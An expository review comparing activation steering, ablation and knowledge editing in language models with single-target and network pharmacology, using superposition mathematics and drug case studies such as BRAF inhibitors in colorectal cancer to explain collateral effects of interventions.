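# Single-target and network-aware interventions on language model internals, and their collateral effects

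## Changing a model from the inside: ablation, steering and editing

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses billions of learned numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far. Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further, which shifts many weights at once, or by wording the prompt differently. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation between input and output, can instead alter one piece of that computation. They can switch off a component (ablation), push the model's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs (steering), or rewrite the weights behind one stored fact (knowledge editing). These interventions often have unintended effects on other behavior, and sometimes fail to change behavior that should have changed.

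### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and for every token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, to which each layer adds something. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of intervention methods, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

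h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes stays there for every later layer to read, unless a later one cancels it. So changing the stream at layer 10 also changes the input to every later layer.

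The attention step moves information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several parallel *heads*, which add their outputs to the stream independently. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. In "the report was long, so she cut it", a head might carry information about the report to the position of "it".

The *feed-forward* step processes each token separately. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a key-value memory. Each neuron's key detects a pattern in the stream, and its value is a vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Researchers who edit facts usually modify these layers.

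The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. The neurons therefore have to share dimensions, which is one reason single components so often turn out to have several functions.

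Interventions on the stream are based on the idea that concepts correspond to *directions* in it. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the dot product h·v measures how much of the concept is present in the state h. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for this linear representation hypothesis in *From Weights to Activations*, covering concepts from simple ones such as sentiment or the language of a text to more complex ones such as truthfulness. Their argument, like the methods below, requires only that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work in practice. They do not claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model.

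### Three operations

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the stream:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the strength, or dose, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. For example, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector at one layer (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google) and at every token of the prompt and the reply. It also multiplies α by the typical length of the stream vector at that layer, so that the same α gives a comparable push at different depths.

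The direction usually comes from a *difference of means*. To find one for conciseness, a researcher writes about 50 prompts in two versions each, one that calls for a brief reply and one that calls for a long reply. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the stream at the last token of each prompt, subtracts within each pair, and averages the differences:

d = mean of [h(brief version) − h(long version)], v = d / ‖d‖

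Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the topic, and averaging tends to reduce accidental differences in individual pairs. Any systematic differences between the two sets stay in v, including unintended ones. For example, if the prompts for brief replies also happen to be blunt, v points partly toward bluntness.

Ong and colleagues point out that researchers use "difference of means" loosely. Some well-known methods subtract the activations for a single pair of prompts without averaging, take the main axis of variation among the paired differences instead of their mean, or shift the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream. Directions can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

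Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The subtraction removes the state's entire component along v, so that h'·v = 0, and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In a two-dimensional stream with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), h·v = 2, and the new state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Steering with α = −2 would give the same result for this token. For a token with h·v = 5, steering at −2 would leave a component of 3 along v. For a token with none of the concept, it would push that component to −2, while ablation would change nothing. Later layers can still add v back into the stream after ablation at one layer, so lasting removal requires repeating the ablation at each of them.

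Simpler forms of ablation include setting the output of a neuron or a head to zero, or turning down one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, adjusted features this way in image models, replacing a feature's activation a with a(1 + m), where m = −1 switches the feature off and m = 1 doubles it. In one case, a model misclassified a photograph of a melanoma because the word "regular" appeared across it. Switching off a single feature that responds to text in images restored the correct diagnosis.

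Editing changes the weights themselves. If W is the matrix that holds the values of a feed-forward layer, the edit is

W' = W + ΔW

and the methods differ mainly in how they choose ΔW (the best known uses a matrix of the simplest kind, of rank one). When the neurons of that layer have activations s, the layer used to add sW to the stream and now adds sW + sΔW. An input that barely activates the affected neurons therefore passes through almost unchanged. An input that activates them for some unrelated reason gets the edit as well.

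Written this way, all three operations add a vector to the residual stream, and they differ in how that vector depends on the input.

| Operation | What it adds to the stream | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | αv, the same for every token | While the researcher applies it |
| Directional ablation | −(h·v)v, larger where the concept is strong | While the researcher applies it |
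| Editing | sΔW, only where the affected neurons are active | Until someone restores the old weights |

### What can go wrong with a concise model

If a developer steers a long-winded chatbot toward conciseness, its replies get shorter, as intended, but the steering may also have several side effects.

The replies may turn cold. The prompts used to derive the steering direction were curt as well as brief, so the developer has added some curtness along with the brevity. This is an *off-target effect*, an unintended change that occurs because the intervention also affects something other than its target.

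The replies may also contain fewer worked examples, even if nothing in the vector concerns examples, because a two-sentence reply has no room for one. This is a *downstream effect*, an unintended change that arises because the target itself feeds other functions. Off-target and downstream effects are both *collateral effects*, but a more precise intervention would remove only the off-target ones. If the developer used a direction that represented only brevity, the coldness would disappear but the examples would still be missing. The developer would have to accept that loss or make up for it with another change.

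The last possibility is that a change that should follow from the new behavior doesn't happen. For example, the chatbot may still announce "a detailed, step-by-step explanation" and then give only two sentences. This problem is most familiar from fact editing. If a model is edited to reflect that a woman has moved to a firm in Oslo, its answer about the city she works in should change too. Researchers call these expected consequences *ripple effects*, and a missing one is a failure even if the edit changes nothing it shouldn't.

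Telling these cases apart in real data is harder. Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B toward and away from minimal answers and had a larger model rate the replies on 67 behaviors, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. Between the strongest push away and the strongest push toward minimal answers, the score for giving examples fell by 0.92 and the score for initiative by 0.90, among the largest side effects they found in that model. But a good part of the drop in initiative is the intended effect, because their rating instructions define a minimal answer as one that sticks to what the user asked, and initiative as volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for. The loss of examples is more likely to be a real side effect, though the scores alone don't show whether it came from an impure vector or from brevity itself.

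In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to be concise. A judge model then compared each concise reply with a neutral one. It rated the concise reply as more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and as more helpful in 23.2%, where 50% would mean no difference. The study used no steering vector, so a badly built one can't explain the result. Brevity and apparent expertise seem to be linked in the models, or at least in the judge's ratings.

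Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise in one of the models, Llama 3, by steering it toward expertise while the prompt still asked for concise replies. The win rate for expertise rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the win rate for conciseness fell from 0.81 to 0.37. They suggest that a reply needs a minimum length to sound expert. If so, shortening replies would itself reduce expertise, and a cleaner steering direction could not prevent that. This explanation seems plausible, but an expertise vector that also made replies wordier would produce the same figures. They also concede that "unintended" is a subjective label. A user who asks for short answers may be happy to lose the examples.

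### Single-target and network-aware interventions

A researcher chooses and judges a *single-target intervention* by its effect on one component, direction or fact. To choose a *network-aware intervention*, the researcher explicitly estimates or limits its effects on the rest of the model. Either kind can involve one component or many.

Some interventions are easy to misclassify because of how many sites they change. Adding the conciseness vector at all 34 layers is single-target if the developer considered only reply length when choosing the intervention. An edit that alters weights at dozens of sites is also single-target if it came from a search that kept whatever raised one benchmark score. However, a vector added at a single layer is network-aware if the developer picked it from several candidates because it disturbed other behaviors least.

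The repair by Cho and colleagues falls between single-target and network-aware intervention. They were addressing a known side effect, and they chose the layer that best restored expertise while preserving text quality. But they set no explicit limit on changes to conciseness or the ten other style traits in their study, so the repair is closer to two stacked single-target interventions. Fluency checks are similarly hard to classify. Many researchers reduce the strength of an intervention when the text starts to break down, which is a limit of a sort, but it guards only against collapse and gives little information about any particular behavior.

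Measuring side effects afterwards makes an intervention network-aware only if a bad result leads the researcher to choose a different one. These measurements are also often limited. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a proper evaluation of steering needs to measure the target's response across a range of strengths, the effects on behaviors that should stay the same, and the general loss of capability. A comparison of steering methods that it discusses scored fluency, instruction following and the presence of the target concept, but did not test for changes in other concepts. People can also correct a fault without much understanding of it. All eight practitioners whom Labarta and colleagues interviewed corrected both of the faults set for them. Some had not identified the fault or the component responsible, but their fixes would still pass a test of the target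 alone.

### Words from pharmacology

Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of drugs. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, explicitly applies it to interventions on single neurons. A low dose is inert, a dose within the "therapeutic window" controls the behavior, and an overdose is toxic, meaning the text collapses. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) includes tests named "dose response" and "off-target preservation". The preservation test measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift on a fixed set of 32 prompts, and a shift could be either an off-target effect or a downstream one.

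Steering research sometimes borrows arguments from pharmacology as well as terms. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) uses the EC50, the dose that produces half of the maximum effect, to compare steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. If a vector has more effect in one setting at a given dose, or steering strength, it may be more potent there, reaching the same effect at a lower dose, or it may have a larger maximum effect. As with a drug, a measurement at one dose can't separate the two. Pinto does not use every term in its pharmacological sense, however. In pharmacology, efficacy is the largest effect a drug can produce, whereas Pinto uses "coherent efficacy" for whether the text still makes sense at a given dose.

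Interpretability researchers have borrowed words such as "dose" and "off-target" from pharmacology, and some of its measurement methods. It is unclear how much of pharmacology's reasoning applies to language models, and in particular whether interventions on one feature, direction or fact fail for the same reasons as drugs aimed at one protein.

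## Why drugs aimed at a single target fail

Most drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does, usually by blocking it. Since the 1990s, companies have mostly developed them through *target-based discovery*. Researchers choose a protein that seems to drive a disease, screen large collections of molecules for the one that binds it best, and test the result in cells, animals and finally patients. They usually want the molecule to be selective, meaning it binds its target strongly and other proteins weakly or not at all.

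Network pharmacology, which studies drugs as interventions on whole networks of interacting proteins, began with the criticism that selectivity is not enough. In a densely connected system, a drug that acts on a single protein will often fail even when it hits that protein perfectly, because the network compensates for the loss or because healthy tissue needs the protein too. The proposed remedy is to act on several proteins at once, often with only a partial effect on each, but this can fail for a disease even when the criticism of single-target drugs is right about it.

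Advocates differ greatly in how strongly they claim that single-target drugs fail. Masoudi-Nejad, Mousavian and Bozorgmehr (2013), in *Drug-target and disease networks*, wrote that interventions at single nodes cannot effectively treat complex diseases. Csermely, Ágoston and Pongor (2005), in *The efficiency of multi-target drugs*, wrote only that single-target drugs might not always have the desired effect, and that several partial actions might often work better. The weaker claim is more useful for comparison because a few successful single-target drugs are enough to refute the stronger one.

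### Several weak hits instead of one strong one

Csermely and colleagues modeled the cell as a network in which each node is a protein or gene and each link is an interaction. They measured how well the network holds together by its *efficiency*, which adds up one divided by the length of the shortest path, d(i, j), for every pair of nodes:

E = Σ 1/d(i, j)

In a chain A → B → C, the path lengths are 1 (A to B), 1 (B to C) and 2 (A to C), so E = 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5. Removing the link from A to B leaves only the path from B to C, and E falls to 1. In this model, a drug that halves the strength of a link doubles its length. Halving the strength of both links gives E = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25, so weakening both links does almost as much damage as removing one.

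They report a similar result for the network of genes that regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*. Partially inactivating three to five nodes did as much damage as removing the single most damaging node, which had 72 links. Spreading an attack across the network could also do more damage even when it affected the same number of links, so the advantage does not come only from affecting more links.

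However, efficiency measures damage to the network. Csermely and colleagues acknowledge that this suits antibiotics, which are meant to damage the bacterium. A drug for diabetes or psychosis has to correct one process and leave the others alone, and an intervention that disturbs the whole network more per hit could easily have more side effects. They argue for safety on separate grounds: a molecule that binds several proteins usually binds each of them weakly, and weak binding may leave more of a protein's normal activity intact.

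The name "network pharmacology" goes back to a two-page comment by Andrew Hopkins, *Network pharmacology* (2007), and a longer paper he published in 2008. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim, 2026) credits Hopkins with the modern form of the idea that disease emerges from interactions in a connected system rather than from a single faulty part. This idea could explain the two main reasons candidate drugs fail, lack of effect and toxicity.

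Other critics of target-based discovery suggested a more practical approach: test compounds in whole animals and measure the activity of the disease pathway directly. Metabolic networks respond unpredictably to targeted interventions and tend to keep their function stable when disturbed, but this approach doesn't require a complete map of the network. It also treats the network's complexity as a source of new treatments, because a compound with one known action usually has many others, some of which may be useful.

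### Telling the causes apart

The case for network pharmacology often runs together several causes of failure that call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the drug binds proteins other than its target. Pralsetinib, a lung cancer drug, is a selective inhibitor of RET, a *kinase* (an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching a phosphate group to them). Yet *Combinatorial prediction of therapeutic perturbations using causally inspired neural networks* (Gonzalez, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 known targets for it. Extra binding can help or harm. Any harm comes from the binding itself rather than from the network, so a more selective molecule would solve the problem.

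Selectivity doesn't help if the target itself has several functions. The enzymes BACE1 and γ-secretase help produce amyloid-β, the protein fragment that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. *From Single Target to Multitarget/Network Therapeutics in Alzheimer's Therapy* (Zheng, Fridkin and Youdim, 2014) reports that completely knocking out either enzyme caused serious side effects, presumably because the body also needs them for other things. Moderately inhibiting both at once was effective in a mouse model of the disease and showed no sign of toxicity. This is fairly direct evidence for partly inhibiting several targets, although it comes from mice.

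A drug can also block its target and still fail because the network compensates. Another route may take over, or feedback may restore the activity that the drug removed. Several Alzheimer's drugs inhibit acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger in the brain. After a year of treatment, the amount and activity of the enzyme in patients' spinal fluid had increased. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the drugs have a limited effect.

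Sometimes a drug fails because a dose that blocks its target enough to help is also unsafe. Nerve cells use NMDA receptors for learning and memory, but too much activity at these receptors can kill the cells. Dizocilpine binds the receptor tightly and blocks its normal activity along with the excess. Memantine binds much more weakly and leaves quickly, so it can dampen the excess while sparing most normal signaling. Memantine reached the market as an Alzheimer's drug, whereas the other blockers of this receptor failed in advanced trials, largely because of their side effects.

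Zheng and colleagues attribute memantine's main effect to the NMDA receptor, and its good safety record to weak, brief binding there. They think its action on several other receptors may also contribute to its benefits. Memantine is therefore clearer evidence for acting partially on a target than for acting on several targets.

Finally, the target may not contribute to the disease. A protein can be unusually active in patients only because the disease makes it so. Blocking it would then not help, even if the drug worked perfectly and the network did not compensate.

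If a trial records only whether patients improve, researchers can't tell whether a drug failed because the network compensated or because the target was wrong. Zheng and colleagues note that in the preceding decade no new Alzheimer's drug had passed the last phase of trials, because none improved patients' cognition enough. They take this as support for multi-target drugs, but the result would be the same if the drugs acted on processes that don't drive the disease. To find out which happened, researchers have to measure the disease process during treatment. If it declines and then returns to its earlier level, the network has compensated. If it stays low and the patient is no better, the target was probably wrong, or treatment came too late.

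### Side effects from perfect binding

A selective drug can disturb a neighboring pathway through *retroactivity*, a backward influence from a target on the proteins that activate it. In *Kinase inhibitors can produce off-target effects and activate linked pathways by retroactivity*, Wynn, Ventura and colleagues (2011) studied this effect in computer models with no feedback connections.

Suppose kinase A activates two others, B and C, each of which starts its own pathway. To activate a molecule of C, a molecule of A has to bind to it, and during that time it can't activate B. A drug that binds only to active C keeps it from returning to its inactive form. This leaves less inactive C for A to bind, so more of A is free to activate B. The drug thus strengthens B's pathway without binding to A or B, and it can even switch on a pathway that had been off.

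The drug acts directly only on its target, and the disturbance spreads through the target's connections. Wynn and colleagues call this an off-target effect, but it has more in common with a downstream effect, even though it first travels upstream.

It's less clear how much retroactivity matters in practice. Wynn and colleagues tried 5,000 random combinations of reaction rates and protein amounts, and counted a side effect when the active or inactive form of B changed by at least 10% of the total. Only 1.6% of the combinations produced one, but the share rose to 73.9% when they restricted several parameters to ranges that favor side effects. The properties of the kinases mattered much more than how tightly the drug bound, so improving the drug's binding would not reliably remove the problem.

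The effect also weakened in larger networks. Under the same favorable conditions, the share fell to 13.5% in a seven-kinase network with a longer blocked pathway, and to zero when A activated six kinases directly.

Catozzi, Di-Bella and colleagues (2016), in *Signaling cascades transmit information downstream and upstream but unlikely simultaneously*, later simulated chains of three kinases. Only 2% of their random parameter sets carried signals well in both directions. They conclude that retroactivity is usually negligible in a pathway that works efficiently in the normal direction. However, they sampled parameter values evenly, and the values in real cells are probably not evenly distributed. They also cite laboratory experiments in which disturbances traveled backward, including from one branch of a real pathway to another. Retroactivity is probably a real but minor source of drug side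 effects, and it means that even a drug that binds only its target can affect other parts of the network.

### BRAF inhibitors in colorectal cancer

A clear example of compensation comes from cancer drugs that block the kinase BRAF. BRAF is part of a chain that tells cells to grow:

EGFR → RAS → RAF → MEK → ERK

EGFR is a receptor on the cell surface, and RAF is a small family of kinases that includes BRAF and CRAF. The V600E mutation leaves BRAF permanently switched on, so the cell gets the signal to grow without an outside trigger. The mutation occurs in about 8–12% of metastatic colorectal cancers and is also common in melanoma, a skin cancer.

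Drugs that block RAF kinases shrink many melanomas with BRAF mutations. Corcoran, in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium*, gives response rates of about 60–80% in melanoma but only about 5% in colorectal cancer. (A response means that the tumor shrinks by a set amount or disappears.) *Personalizing Colon Cancer Therapeutics* reports that only one of 19 evaluable patients with colorectal cancer responded in a trial of vemurafenib, one of these drugs. The target and the type of drug were the same in both cancers, so binding to other molecules is unlikely to explain the difference, which must come largely from the rest of the cell.

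*Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies* sets out how a colorectal tumor gets around the drug:

1. The drug blocks mutant BRAF, and ERK activity falls.
2. ERK normally holds back the signals above it in the chain. With less ERK activity, this brake comes off.
3. Receptors on the cell surface, EGFR in particular, drive RAS harder.
4. RAS causes RAF proteins to pair up, and these pairs resist the drug.
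5. The pairs switch MEK and ERK back on, and the tumor keeps growing.

*Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* reports that ERK activity in lab-grown colorectal cancer cells was rising again within 24 hours of treatment with vemurafenib. Corcoran found that RAF inhibitors suppressed the ERK pathway completely in melanoma but only briefly in colorectal cancer. Melanoma cells have less EGFR, which may be why feedback does not reactivate the pathway in them as it does in colorectal cancer cells.

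The obvious response is to block BRAF and EGFR together. The BEACON trial tested the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib with cetuximab, an antibody that blocks EGFR, in previously treated patients. A later trial, BREAKWATER, added the same pair to chemotherapy as the first treatment for metastatic disease. BREAKWATER's response rates come from Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues (2025), *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer*, and the other figures come from *A New Era of Salvage-Line Treatment for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*.

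| Trial | Treatment | Response rate | Median survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEACON | Control | 2% | 5.9 months |
| BEACON | Encorafenib + cetuximab | 20% | 8.4 months |
| BEACON | Encorafenib + cetuximab + binimetinib (blocks MEK) | 26% | 9.0 months |
| BREAKWATER | Standard chemotherapy | 40.0% | 15.1 months |
| BREAKWATER | Encorafenib + cetuximab + chemotherapy | 60.9% | 30.3 months |

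The benefit within each trial is large, but neither trial isolates the effect of blocking EGFR, because neither includes a group on encorafenib alone. The evidence for that effect comes from the laboratory work and from comparing separate trials (about 5% for a single drug and 20% for the pair). Kopetz and colleagues also say they don't know which mechanisms explain the benefit of adding the pair to chemotherapy. But the laboratory measurements show the feedback directly, so it is very likely an important part of the explanation.

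Blocking a third protein, MEK, in BEACON added side effects and did not improve survival over the pair, according to *Real-World Evidence as a Driver of Precision Oncology and Personalized Therapeutic Sequencing*. Blocking EGFR also causes side effects, because healthy skin uses the receptor. In BREAKWATER, 15.2% of patients on the combination developed an acne-like rash, compared with 0.4% on standard treatment.

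Tumors can also become resistant to the combinations. *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer* (Ahronian and Corcoran, 2015) reports that the first known mechanisms of resistance all switch the same pathway back on. This is good evidence that researchers were targeting the right pathway and that the single drugs failed because of compensation.

The case therefore supports network pharmacology's explanation of why single-target drugs fail, but it fits less well with the idea of acting weakly on many targets. The successful treatment combines two selective drugs, and researchers chose the second target by tracing one feedback loop, without needing a map of the whole network.

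### Where one target is enough

Imatinib (Gleevec) stops the progression of chronic myeloid leukemia by inhibiting BCR-ABL, a mutated kinase that makes white blood cells multiply. Gonzalez and colleagues cite it as a success of target-based discovery, along with trastuzumab, an antibody against a receptor that some breast cancers produce in excess. But Csermely and colleagues list imatinib among effective drugs that act on many targets.

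Imatinib can fairly be called either a single-target or a multi-target drug. It binds other proteins, but its action on BCR-ABL explains its effect on chronic myeloid leukemia. Counting it as evidence for multi-target drugs would require showing that the other binding contributes to the benefit. BRAF inhibitors in melanoma are another partial success for a single target, although doctors now usually combine them with a MEK inhibitor. In both diseases, the cancer depends heavily on one mutated protein, and the cells can't quickly compensate for losing it.

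Drugs also succeed more often when human genetic evidence links their target to the disease (Minikel et al., 2024). Such evidence mainly helps researchers avoid wrong targets. If carriers of a gene variant get a disease more often, the gene's protein is more likely to be a cause of the disease than a consequence. The variant also has its effect in living people, whose bodies have had a lifetime to compensate for it. Genetic evidence is less useful for predicting whether a strong drug would be safe, since most variants change a protein's activity only slightly.

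Advocates of multi-target drugs often quote an overall failure rate instead. Abdelsayed (2025), in *AI-Driven Polypharmacology in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, writes that about 90% of single-target candidates for complex diseases fail in late-stage trials, often because their developers overlooked that biological systems are networked. This figure can't show that having one target was the problem without a comparable rate for multi-target candidates at the same stage. It also combines failures from all five causes. Allemailem and colleagues, who favor network pharmacology, warn against summarizing these failures with a universal rate, because the importance of each mechanism depends on the disease, the target and the stage of development.

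### What network-based design has delivered

Drugs with several targets are now common. Abdelsayed's examples include tirzepatide, which acts on two hormone receptors and lowers blood sugar and weight more than comparable single-target drugs, and cancer drugs that inhibit several kinases. He also mentions that drugs activating two receptors of the PPAR family raised safety concerns. These examples show that acting on several targets can work, but not that researchers can find the right set by analyzing a network. Allemailem and colleagues say that it is still difficult to design multi-target activity in advance.

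PDGrapher, a neural network developed by Gonzalez and colleagues, is a recent attempt to do so. It starts from the activity of a cell's genes in a diseased state and in the desired state. It then uses a map of 10,716 proteins and about 152,000 interactions to rank the genes that a treatment should target to turn the first state into the second. A second part of the system predicts how the cell would respond, which helps check the proposed targets during training.

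Gonzalez and colleagues tested PDGrapher on existing data from cancer cells. It predicted a compound's targets from gene activity before and after treatment, and a prediction counted as accurate if at least one of its top choices was correct. Its best result against other methods was on a line of breast cancer cells, where it was accurate for 20.4% of samples, compared with 7.1% for the next best method. Its lead was at most 1.09 percentage points on data from cells in which researchers had switched off a single gene. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that such changes leave a weaker signal, and note that cells can compensate for the loss of one gene.

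PDGrapher is progress, but still far from a treatment. The tests measured how well it recovered the targets of known compounds, not whether a new combination would help a patient. The treated cells in the data also carry whatever side effects the compound had, so matching them doesn't necessarily restore health. Cancer cells in a dish also can't reveal harm to the heart or the liver. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that maps of protein interactions are noisy and incomplete, and that their method assumes no hidden common causes, which is hard to verify.

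The five causes of failure differ most clearly in what would fix them:

1. **Extra binding.** The drug binds proteins other than its target. A more selective drug would fix this.
2. **Several functions.** The target also does work that healthy tissue needs, or its connections carry the disturbance into other pathways. A more selective drug would not help, but a weaker action or a different target might.
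3. **Compensation.** Parallel routes or feedback restore the disease process. Blocking the escape route as well can help, if researchers can find it.
4. **Too narrow a dose range.** The dose that helps lies too near the dose that harms. A drug that acts more gently or more briefly on the same target may widen the range.
5. **Wrong target.** The target does not drive the disease. Neither better binding nor a different dose would help, and researchers need another target.

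## Polysemanticity and superposition as causes of collateral effects

Interventions on language models can affect unintended features, much as many drugs bind proteins they weren't designed to bind. Two properties of neural networks make this likely. *Polysemanticity* means that a single component, such as a neuron, responds to several unrelated things, for example legal citations and the names of birds. *Superposition* means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular and some overlap.

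Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* illustrates this with two features at 45° to the axes of two neurons, in directions such as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, but each neuron responds to both features. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the state is (0.71, 0.71). Switching off the first neuron leaves (0, 0.71), which contains half of the first feature and minus one half of the second. Removing the first feature's direction instead would have deleted that feature without affecting the second. Polysemanticity without superposition therefore causes collateral effects mainly when an intervention targets neurons, while superposition can also cause them when it targets directions.

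Features that often occur together need not have overlapping directions in a model. "December" and "Christmas" appear in many of the same texts, but if their directions are perpendicular, steering along one has no direct effect on the other. Co-occurrence can still contaminate the steering vector. A difference of means computed from texts that mention both words will contain some of each direction, much as a vector for brevity can contain bluntness.

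### Why networks store features in overlapping directions

The standard demonstration comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input x was a list of feature strengths. A feature was absent with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

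h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the bias b can lower the values beforehand so that small positive ones also become zero.

How the network represented five features of unequal importance in two dimensions depended on the features' sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

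An example with two features in one dimension shows how sharing can reduce error. Suppose the network gives the features the directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then indicates the first feature and a negative h the second, and the network fails only when both are present. If the features are on/off and each is present with probability p, the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other gives an error of p. When p is 5%, the error is 0.005 if the features share the dimension and 0.05 if one is ignored.

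Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, later repeated the experiment more carefully, using three random starts for each setting, and found no superposition when there were as many dimensions as features. His first runs had suggested otherwise at very high sparsity, but only because he had stopped training too early. With 160 features in 20 dimensions and 99% sparsity, each feature overlapped slightly with very many others, an arrangement he calls diffuse sharing. He found neither opposite pairs nor a few dedicated dimensions.

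The arrangement of features affects how many others an intervention disturbs. Changing one feature in an opposite pair disturbs one other feature, whereas changing a feature under diffuse sharing slightly disturbs nearly all the others. Large language models probably have far more features than dimensions, which would put them closer to diffuse sharing, but nobody has a full list of their features to check this against.

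Other work has used more realistic data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Words that occurred together often got directions that pointed partly the same way, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. These patterns were clearest when the compression was severe or when training penalized large weights. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found similar alignment among 32 scales of meaning, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in Llama and Qwen models.

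*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural interference, which reflects how concepts relate, from incidental interference between unrelated features. If steering toward December also activates the Christmas feature, a researcher could choose a vector that avoids Christmas, but this may remove part of how the model represents December. Avoiding overlap between unrelated features does not carry the same risk.

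### How pushing one feature moves another

Let f_i be the unit vector for feature i, and call the dot product h·f_j the readout of feature j. Steering along f_i with strength α changes this readout to

(h + αf_i)·f_j = h·f_j + α(f_i·f_j)

The readout of feature j therefore changes by α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it stays the same only if they are perpendicular.

The smallest symmetrical example has three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in trained networks. The cosine of 120° is −1/2, so steering by α along one vector raises that vector's readout by α and lowers each of the other two by α/2.

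Directional ablation can do damage even when the target is absent. Suppose the state contains only the second feature, so h = f₂. Its dot product with the first direction is −1/2, although the first feature isn't active. Removing the component along f₁ gives

h′ = f₂ + ½f₁, h′·f₂ = 1 − ¼ = 0.75

The intervention has removed a quarter of the second feature, even though the first feature, its target, was absent. In general, projecting f_i out of a state that contains only feature j multiplies the readout of j by 1 − (f_i·f_j)². The readout therefore shrinks whether f_i·f_j is positive or negative.

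The table shows several interventions on the same state, which contains only the second feature.

| Intervention | Readout of first | Readout of second | Readout of third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Steer along the first, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Steer along the first, α = −2 | −2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Project out the first direction | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Subtract the first feature's own contribution | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

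The intervention in the last row leaves this state unchanged because the first feature contributes nothing to it. It causes the least collateral change of the interventions, but it requires knowing the first feature's true activation, which is 0 here, whereas the dot product gives −0.5. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to estimate these true activations.

### From three features to 100,000

In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so steering by α moves any other readout by only about 0.016α. With 100,000 features, however, the squares of these changes add up to about 24α². The square root is 4.9α, so the other readouts together move almost five times as far as the target's own, although even the most affected feature would usually shift by only about 0.07α.

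A cleverer arrangement of the directions would barely reduce this total. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the minimum for d unit vectors in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders:

Σ (f_i·f_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others sum to at least 23.4 on average, compared with 24.4 for random directions. Training can influence which features overlap, but it can barely reduce this sum. When the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible, a steering vector of a given length causes the same total squared change in the readouts wherever it points. Changing its direction to reduce the effect on one feature therefore increases the effect on others.

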